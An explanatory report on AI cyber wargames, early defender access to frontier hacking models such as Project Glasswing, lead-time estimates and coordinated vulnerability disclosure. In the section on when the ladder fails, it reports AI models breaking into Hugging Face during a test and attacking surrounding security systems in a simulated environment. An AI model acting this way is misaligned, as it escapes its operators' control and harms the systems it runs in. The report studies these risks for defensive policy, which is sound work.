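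The exercise couldn't test whether the Army needs such tools, because the scenario assumed that people would be too slow. Some of the companies that took part sell them. But the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product, so the exercise doesn't seem to have been just a sales event.

European officials faced a harder political problem in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). At each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards,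 so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attacks.

The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no trustworthy way to judge the model's abilities and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They couldn't decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was.

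Governments can fix much of this before a crisis by agreeing on thresholds, hiring people to evaluate models, and reviewing their own defences. But one proposal at the exercises was to simulate attacks on critical systems. A realistic simulation would need a capable attacker, which is the problem that a tabletop exercise avoids.

AI companies also hold exercises. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Anthropic declined to comment. The article describes executives at several companies planning for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster, with a focus on educating members of Congress. That planning might improve the laws that follow a disaster, but it is not aimed at keeping services such as water running. Many people in the industry also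 told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. They may be right, but rehearsing for the event gives them no new evidence about when it will happen.

### A live exercise without AI

In a live exercise, attackers break into simulated networks while defenders try to stop them, so the players have to carry out their decisions rather than just describe them. NATO's main annual exercise of this kind is Cyber Coalition. The 2026 edition ran for seven days from a cyber range in Tallinn, with some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 NATO members and five partner countries, according to The Irish Times (2026). Other reports give 1,300 participants (Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia*) or more than 2,000 (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride*). Locked Shields, a separate exercise in Tallinn, had more than 4,000 participants from 41 countries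 in 2026 (CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*).

In 2026, the teams in Cyber Coalition defended digital versions of their own countries against a red team of NATO hackers, amid a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation. In earlier years they had defended an imaginary ally. Each country adapted the general storyline to its own systems. UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia* (2026) reports that the fictional enemy used the targets and methods of Russian intelligence services, much as British bank tests imitate known groups. In another part of the exercise, participants had to analyse malicious software that NATO's own cyber specialists had written for a simulated anti-drone system.

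Ireland took part with more than 90 people, including staff from its health service and 18 from its electricity company. It also had lawyers to work on the rules for cooperating with other countries. One of its two teams lost control of its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other kept the power on throughout. Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major in the Irish Defence Forces, said, "We came out in very good shape." Her claim seems fair as a judgment of Ireland's defences against human attackers.

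"At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," said Alan Sewell, one of Cyber Coalition's lead planners. The Irish Times attributes this to concerns about security and ethics. Those concerns are reasonable after the accidents of July 2026, especially as about 1,600 people connected to the exercise remotely, which would make it much harder to seal than AISI's ranges. But NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, warned in the same week that AI could shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or even minutes. The exercise provides no direct evidence of how the 34 countries would cope if that happened.

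It also leaves out the long preparation before an attack. According to UNN, Ellermann-Kingombe said that preparations for a December 2025 attack on Polish energy and heating plants had begun about nine months earlier. A seven-day exercise can't show whether defenders would notice an intruder, human or program, that stays quiet for most of a year.

NATO had included AI in a smaller way in June 2026, at a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The exercise combined cyberattacks on a fictional country's infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation. The teams protected the critical systems in two of three scenarios, according to an analysis cited by La Nouvelle Tribune. Planners can include false news stories at little risk because they are far easier to contain than a hacking agent, but including them doesn't test whether AI could break into the networks.

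### An AI agent as the opponent

Planners can also let a model make the enemy's decisions without letting it hack anything. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran a tabletop game in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's developers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in summer 2027, with Chinese forces surrounding Taiwan and American forces needing ports, railways and roads to mobilise.

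Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, freight rail and the AI software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first move, the American players spread their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days. When the players protected the main transport hubs, the agent kept attacking ports but also targeted the companies that run logistics software. In the third move, it tried to corrupt the data that planners use to schedule cargo.

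CSIS concludes that the agent was effective at mimicking Beijing and made the game more realistic. Supporting the first claim requires comparing the agent's moves with, for example, those of China specialists playing the same side or what Chinese officials decided in a past crisis. CSIS doesn't report such a comparison. Models' choices have differed from people's even in a simple guessing game, and an agent can make sensible, adaptive moves without making the moves Beijing would.

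The rules also favoured an attacker who moves second. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens. However the defenders distribute theirs, at least one of the ten targets will have two tokens or fewer, and an attacker who has seen the defence can win that target with five. The defenders would have lost something even to a fairly simple program. The losses are therefore no evidence of whether a real attack would succeed, though the sequence of attacks might still give a port operator ideas about what to protect.

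According to the congressional committee's account, published on EIN Presswire, the game examined what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. That capability was a premise of the game, so Red Kraken only had to choose where to place tokens.

CSIS wants Congress to use such agents to test the provisions of new laws while drafting them. Agents would make it easy to play a scenario hundreds of times, which is impossible with busy politicians. But games that all used the same agent and rules would repeat the same mistakes.

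A model could also act as umpire, although Red Kraken didn't have to because the token rules decided each move. The umpire would have to judge from a written description whether an attack works, which was also the weakness of Frenos's study of attack plans. A language model may rule more consistently than a tired human expert, but its rulings could still be wrong.

### How far can anyone trust the results?

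Games are open to several objections because the designers' beliefs shape the story, an umpire's opinion can decide the outcome, and few groups play each scenario. In a text reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), CSIS researchers acknowledged the last problem in an earlier set of games about cyberattacks. After each game they asked the players, "Are we at war?" and got mixed answers.

The scenarios differed in the number of deaths, the certainty about who was responsible and the strength of the enemy, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference had influenced the players. To test every combination, even with only two settings for each factor, they would need eight versions of the scenario and several groups for each version. The researchers said they would like to run more games to separate the factors.

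RAND's four Robot Insurgency games have similar limitations. The designers changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, and the analysts who watched the games decided which issues mattered most. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. Most of the others were policy analysts, who may be wrong about what a minister would do.

All four groups discussed who was behind the attack. If they were a random sample, this would imply, at 95% confidence, only that at least 47% of similar groups playing this scenario would do so (0.05^(1/4)). The result can't be used to estimate the probability of the crisis itself, because RAND chose the crisis.

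Smith and colleagues defend games as a way to explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter. They sought players with varied backgrounds because a wider range of people may notice more problems, and they plan to look for trends once they have run a scenario often enough. Their defence answers the complaint about small samples well, as long as the aim is to find gaps. A single game is enough to alert officials that nobody has a plan for shutting down infected machines, for example.

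Somebody then has to check whether the gap is real, since the players may not know about an existing plan. Gaps in authority are fairly easy to check, because a lawyer can confirm or refute them without another game. For example, CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that CISA coordinates the national response to a cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies.

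Other supporters claim that games can also forecast. The Pentagon ran the Sigma games in the 1960s with senior officials from the Johnson administration, and the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) calls them a "chillingly accurate forecast" of how the Vietnam War might develop. One famous success is weak evidence, because people remember the games whose forecasts came true. To judge how well games predict, researchers would have to collect all the forecasts from a large set of games, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were right.

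The Sigma games also didn't keep the United States out of the war. Players can dismiss a bad outcome as the umpire's opinion. That was harder after Eligible Receiver, because the red team had got into real military networks.

A good outcome in an exercise may be more dangerous than a bad one if it gives officials false confidence. Players who get through a crisis have shown only that they can handle an attacker as strong as the one the designers imagined. Designers can reduce this risk by making the attacker faster or stronger each round until the plan fails, then reporting the point of failure. Officials would then know which assumption their plan depends on and could ask technical testers whether it still holds.

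### Questions for a game and questions for other tests

If the players are the people who would have to respond, a game can help to answer questions such as these:

- Who can order a private water company or data centre to disconnect, and would the company obey?
- Whom would a bank call on a Sunday night if it found an AI agent in its network?
- How many attacks, or how much damage, would lead the government to declare a national crisis?
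- Which responses rule each other out?
- What information do officials wait for before they decide, and who could supply it?

A game can't answer these:

- How likely is the attack in the scenario to happen next year?
- Could any existing model carry it out, and how quickly?
- Would the alarms detect the attacker, and would the firewall stop it?
- Would a foreign influence campaign change what people believe?
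- Would the response that the players chose have worked?

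## Does giving defenders the strongest model first break the circle?

The designers of a wargame have to guess what an AI attacker can do. If defenders get the newest model before hostile users have one as capable, they can find out by running it. The test also adds little danger if a company has already built the model for other reasons.

Repeated with each new model, this becomes a ladder:

1. A developer trains a model that attacks better than anything hostile users have.
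2. It lends the model to chosen defenders, who search their own systems for flaws and repair them.
3. Months later, hostile users get an equally capable model and find those flaws gone.
4. By then the developer has a stronger model, and the defenders start again.

Defenders who get the strongest model first can always practise against the attack capabilities that hostile users will have next, and nobody has to build an attacker just for a test. Whether this works depends mainly on time. The lead window, *L*, is the time between the first model with a given attack capability and the point when hostile users get that capability. *R* is the time from the start of a test to the last repair. If progress is steady, hostile users catch up with the tested model after *L* months, so the repairs come in time only if *R* is smaller than *L*. The next round of repairs must also be finished before hostile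 users move past the tested model, so the next test has to start within *L* − *R* months of the start of the last one.

If defenders have a five-month lead and repairs take three months, they need to repeat the test with a new model every two months. If repairs take nine months, hostile users will have had an equally capable model for four months by the time defenders finish. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, hostile users' newest model could by then complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the tested model could.

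### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt at such a head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and expected partners to search their code, test finished programs and stage break-ins on their own systems.

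A small group can do a lot of good this way, because fixing a flaw in an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But Apple can't fix a hospital's reused passwords or badly configured servers. Somebody has to find those by running an attacker against the hospital itself.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check this figure while most of the flaws remain secret. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the two most serious categories. Anthropic separately scanned open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings from that scan that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. If the partners' total relies on the model's own ratings, it may need to be reduced by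 a similar proportion.

In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the project had reached about one in a thousand of them.

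Anthropic then repeated the process with its next model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it added Mythos 5 in August to a product that scans customers' code. In October, it opened three levels of access to vetted security teams, each with fewer safeguards than the last. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. The lowest level, Defense Access, blocked 46 of them. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A team with only Defense Access can analyse flaws and malicious software, but it can hardly test its defences against the model at full strength.

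Anthropic now claims, based on a survey of some of its partners, that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The security company VulnCheck has tried to check Anthropic's claims against public records. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and reports only two known to have been exploited by attackers. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the project has been oversold, but a successful head start would also leave few flaws exploited, since its purpose is to close them first. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

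### OpenAI's restricted access

Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI planned to put GPT-6 Astra on general sale and restrict only its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks that exploit them, without human guidance. A small group of testers would get the restricted abilities first, and more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

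An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers include the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them. While Astra was delayed in August, OpenAI had already given vetted defenders a less restricted version of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

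With a general release, defenders' head start depends on the model's safeguards as well as on rivals' progress. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters should catch some of the rest. But a hostile user who gets past both can attack with the strongest model on the day it is released, so defenders have no head start against that person.

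The two programmes also give private companies a public role, since AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. At a panel in June, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast called for a public and transparent process, because companies choosing alone might leave out someone essential. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), he also warned that many organisations couldn't run the models, check the findings and install the repairs even with access.

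### Would the model exist anyway?

A water company can take the model's existence as given because it can't affect whether Anthropic trains one, but that position is harder for Anthropic to justify, since it chose to build the model.

Selling the strongest model to defenders may also help pay for the next one. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* says that Anthropic is in effect selling protection against the kind of model it builds. If this income speeds up development, giving defenders access first creates some of the danger it is meant to reduce.

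Anthropic's answer is that others would build models this capable anyway. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The evidence so far supports the forecast about capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not have prevented that capability by stopping alone. It is harder to say how fast the whole industry would have moved if no company could sell such a model.

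### How long is the lead?

Open-weight models provide the clearest measure of defenders' head start, because a developer can't keep criminals from using a model it has published. For each open-weight model, AISI finds the earlier closed model it matches and counts the months between their releases. By this method, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and just under seven on simulated networks. AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders.

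Others have made similar estimates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. Help Net Security reports that the British NCSC, citing AISI's work, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Daniel Castro, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave the June panel his estimate of how far China was behind the United States.

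| Estimate | Lead | Who is catching up |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released in January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | Open-weight models |
| AISI, 2026 | 4–7 months | Open-weight models |
| Barry, 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index |
| NCSC, December 2026 | 4–6 months | Open-weight models |
| Castro, June 2026 | 3–6 months | China |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 6–12 months | Other AI companies |

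The estimated length of the lead depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, about three months earlier. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so by that measure the lead was about five months. The testers also asked for exploits that would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 produced none in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20, so its lag on that skill could not yet be calculated.

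Defenders therefore have several lead windows at once. The shortest is probably for attacks on small, poorly defended networks. Many of the organisations that are last in line for early access have networks like these.

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that frontier models will transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop reads this as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities will be broadly available within the year, but notes that the agencies don't specifically cite any secret sources. The statement is better evidence that governments take the short lead seriously than of how long the lead will last.

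### How long do defenders need?

A four-month lead is easily long enough to patch a single software flaw. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

That average covers only patched bugs, and most had not been patched. By November, open-source maintainers had received about 5,100 of Anthropic's findings, and the company's public records listed 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some fixes may be missing from the records. Still, adding more testers won't help much if repairs lag this far behind discoveries.

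Each user must then install the patch. Testing a whole organisation takes much longer than patching. The British bank tests take 9 to 12 months, longer than even the seven-month upper end of AISI's 2026 estimate.

Some defenders also get the model later than others. The 150 organisations in Glasswing's second group were invited eight weeks after the first partners, and had to meet security requirements before they got access. About six weeks after that invitation, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has few safeguards and could, at least occasionally, take over a small undefended network by itself. A water company in the second group therefore had at most six weeks to find and repair its weaknesses before that release.

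### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that tells US agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

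All of this is voluntary. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE told the June panel that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not to prepare defenders to respond to them. She and others said defenders also need time to confirm the findings, decide what to fix first and coordinate the repairs.

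They are right that few organisations could do all this in a month. But the 30 days are the government's head start over other defenders. What matters most to a private utility is the defenders' head start over criminals, which runs from the trusted partners' access to the public release, and the order sets no minimum for it.

Lengthening the government's exclusive access to the model could even make things worse. Private companies own most American critical infrastructure, as a former intelligence official notes in The Cipher Brief. If the lead over hostile users is four months, 30 days of exclusive government access would use up a quarter of it, and 90 days three quarters. The delay does no harm if the developer would have spent the time on its own safety work anyway. Otherwise it would be better to give the government and the most exposed private operators access at the same time.

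### When the ladder fails

A single jump in capability can exceed the defenders' lead. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months lets defenders test with a model that handles tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as hostile users' models can. If a rival makes a bigger jump in one release and publishes the model, hostile users will have a more capable model than any the defenders tested with. Such jumps can be abrupt. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's hardened network, but its successor succeeded in every run it finished.

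A jump in capability can also cause trouble when defenders get the new model first. Mozilla coped when Mythos Preview found twelve times as many security bugs in Firefox as the older model had, but a volunteer project might not fix that many before its head start ends.

If somebody steals the model, the lead disappears at once. Each organisation with access is another place from which a thief could try to misuse the model, so a wider programme needs better security. Rivals can also shorten the lead through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Decoder reports that a US science adviser has made the same accusation against Moonshot, and suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at writing exploits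 than the leading American models. If so, distillation currently gives rivals only part of the capability.

The model may also be dangerous to the people who test it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any defender outside the company was involved. This casts doubt on the ladder argument's premise that running an existing model adds little risk. OpenAI then paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It later built a simulated version of the test with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

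This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. The ladder protects against people who get a capability later, but it offers little protection against the first system to have it. Whoever runs a new model first must rely on an isolated environment that, at best, an older model has tried to break out of. If the new model attacks without instructions, nobody will have tested any defence against an equally capable attacker.

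Finally, some defences take years to build. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while models would advance substantially within months. The Five Eyes agencies single out unsupported old systems and industrial equipment with long update cycles. An operator who can replace a control system only every ten years will learn about new flaws with each model but be unable to fix most of them. Operators don't need early access to any model to follow the NCSC's advice for internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, which is to replace them or take them offline, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

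## Who should learn of the weaknesses a test finds, and when?

Defenders with early access to strong models can find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them. A report of an unrepaired flaw is as useful to an attacker as to the system's owner, so testers have to decide whom to tell. Software developers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a weakness and publishing it only after they have had time to act.

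### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the software's vendor or, for open-source software, its maintainers.
2. Somebody verifies the flaw by reproducing it and judging how serious it is.
3. A deadline starts to run, by convention 90 days.
4. The vendor or maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
5. The finder publishes the details. If the patch came early, the finder first gives users about 45 days to install it.

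Finders set a deadline for publishing a flaw because a vendor that expects it to stay secret can put off the repair indefinitely, while customers go on using a product they don't know is unsafe. But if the deadline passes before the repair is made, the finder has to either publish an unrepaired flaw or back down and make the next deadline less believable.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each flaw the company's models find before Anthropic reports it, and the report includes a suggested patch if there is one. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will replace the 90-day disclosure deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the target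 is 7 days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

### Repairs lag behind discoveries

In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic claimed that the slow part of software security used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Its evidence is mainly its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below are from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the later ones from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

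| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Not every flaw passes through all four stages. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

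The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but is still low. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most reports were early in their 90 days. But even if all 629 known patches were for the 1,596 oldest reports, the other 967 of those reports had gone more than five months without a known patch. Some of the 967 may be false alarms, flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix, or flaws that were fixed without an announcement.

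The figures support Anthropic's claim, but patching is not the only delay. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Patching can be quick when the finder owns the code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, Anthropic says, because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to rely on volunteers.

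VulnCheck's much lower count of 217 fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck compares that count with 37,966 "reported findings", but most of those are candidates that no maintainer has received. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also thinks that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. VulnCheck's stronger point is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

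Maintainers have complained about the quality and number of reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had already stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many AI-generated ones were worthless.

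Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the main problem is now the number of genuine findings. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. If each took four hours (an invented figure), the team would need 280 hours a month, more than one person working full-time. Many projects don't have even one full-time worker. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

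Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace before sending one project a large number of reports. This keeps volunteer maintainers from getting more reports than they can handle, but they don't know about a flaw, and can't work around it, until Anthropic reports it.

### Weaknesses without a vendor or a patch

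Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody owns the flaw and can fix it, which isn't true of many weaknesses in society's defences. Persuasion experiments show that people are bad at discounting false claims, but nobody is in charge of voters' judgement, so the researchers have no vendor to notify. The manufacturer of an old industrial controller may no longer support it, in which case the only fix is to buy a new one.

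Other weaknesses are shared by too many organisations for a tester to warn each one privately. The AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory relied heavily on default passwords, which many real factories may also use. Writing to every factory would in effect publish the weakness, because some of the letters would leak. Anthropic's policy makes an exception for flaws that affect many software projects at once. In those cases, Anthropic tries to inform and support every maintainer before going public. That is feasible when the projects are listed somewhere, but nobody has a list of every factory with a default password.

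Some weaknesses can be fixed only by changing the law. In the mail-order DNA experiment, several companies recognised the pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and shipped them anyway, because US law controls only the complete DNA. A 90-day deadline puts pressure on a software company because publication embarrasses it and drives customers away. It has much less effect on a legislature, which may need years to pass a law. But legislators may not act at all until the weakness is public. Secrecy would have protected little in the DNA case, since anyone who read the law could see what it left out.

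Officials can sometimes act on a weakness without publicity. The results of Eligible Receiver were classified, yet the Pentagon set up a joint command for network defence 18 months later. The people who heard the results had the authority to create that command. A closed briefing is less likely to work if fixing the weakness depends on thousands of private companies or a public vote.

### How long does secrecy protect anyone?

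Suppose a repair takes 12 months and others have a 5% chance each month of finding the same weakness independently. The chance that someone finds it before the repair is finished is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the total rises to about 93%.

Publishing a weakness at once would tell every attacker about it on the first day, so publication is worthwhile only if it makes the repair much faster. One way to compare publication with secrecy is to count the months in which attackers know about a weakness that is still open. Suppose that a weakness kept secret takes 12 months to repair, that someone else has a chance *p* of finding it each month until then, and that whoever finds it is hostile and starts attacking at the end of that month. The expected exposure under secrecy is then 12 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^12)/*p* months.

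| Monthly chance of rediscovery (invented) | Chance that someone finds it within 12 months | Expected exposure under secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 2.8 months |
| 20% | 93% | 7.3 months |

By this measure, immediate publication is better only if it shortens the repair from 12 months to less than 2.8 months in the first case, or 7.3 in the second. The comparison somewhat understates the case for secrecy, because some finders would be friendly, and one hostile finder can do less damage than all attackers together. It also leaves out a benefit of publication, since users who know about a weakness can protect themselves before the repair, for instance by unplugging the device.

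Secrecy is much safer when the repair is quick. If the repair takes three months, the chance that someone else finds the weakness during that time is 14% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one.

The rate of rediscovery is uncertain, but AI has probably raised it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in May 2026 that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Attackers with those tools would presumably find many of those flaws too. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, but some may be flaws that Claude reported twice, so the count doesn't give a rate of rediscovery.

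The rate of rediscovery also changes over time. It may be low while only chosen defenders have the model that found the flaw, but it rises sharply once hostile users have an equally good model. If the monthly chance is 1% for the first five months and 20% for the next seven, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within the year is 80%. Nearly all of that risk comes after the fifth month, so defenders gain most from secrecy if they finish the repair before hostile users catch up.

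### Between telling everyone and telling no one

| Approach | Suits a weakness that | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | attackers already know about, or users can avoid immediately | It informs attackers who didn't know |
| Delayed publication | one owner can repair within weeks or months | The deadline may pass before the repair |
| Restricted sharing with vetted people | stays dangerous for years | Outsiders can't check the findings, and someone has to choose who gets them |
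| Publishing only that a weakness exists | officials or customers need a reason to act on | Owners don't learn what to repair, and attackers may learn where to look |

Anthropic's ledger is an example of the last approach. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but anyone can later check that the two match. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, an entry contains only the hash and a date. After that, it also gives the flaw's status and estimated severity, and it names the software only when the disclosure period ends. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

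Outsiders can use the ledger to hold Anthropic to its claims, because the company can't quietly rewrite the description of a flaw later. The dates are weaker evidence, since Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The entries don't help a hospital find out whether its software is affected. If Anthropic named the software, the hospital could check, but attackers would also learn which software to target with their models.

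### Restricted access to the protein-screening data

The Microsoft-led study in which AI-redesigned proteins got past DNA screening software is a good example of restricted sharing. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for about two years, including ten months in which the team worked with outside partners on ways to test and repair the screening software. The researchers copied this approach from software security. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after screening companies had widely adopted the patches.

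They still had to decide what to do with the data. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, and others wanted to limit what a malicious reader could learn.

The researchers settled on tiered access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Data and code are tiered by how dangerous they could be, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

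The system also has to last, because biological data can stay dangerous for decades. Its rules cover releasing material once the risk has fallen and passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system permanently. Wittmann and colleagues used the same system in 2026 for the data from their follow-up study on pieces of DNA.

Keeping the details restricted for the long term makes more sense for these screening tools than for most software. With most software, users who have installed a patch lose little if the details of the flaw come out. But the patched screening tools missed about 3% of the most dangerous sequences, so a list of the variants that got through could still help an attacker.

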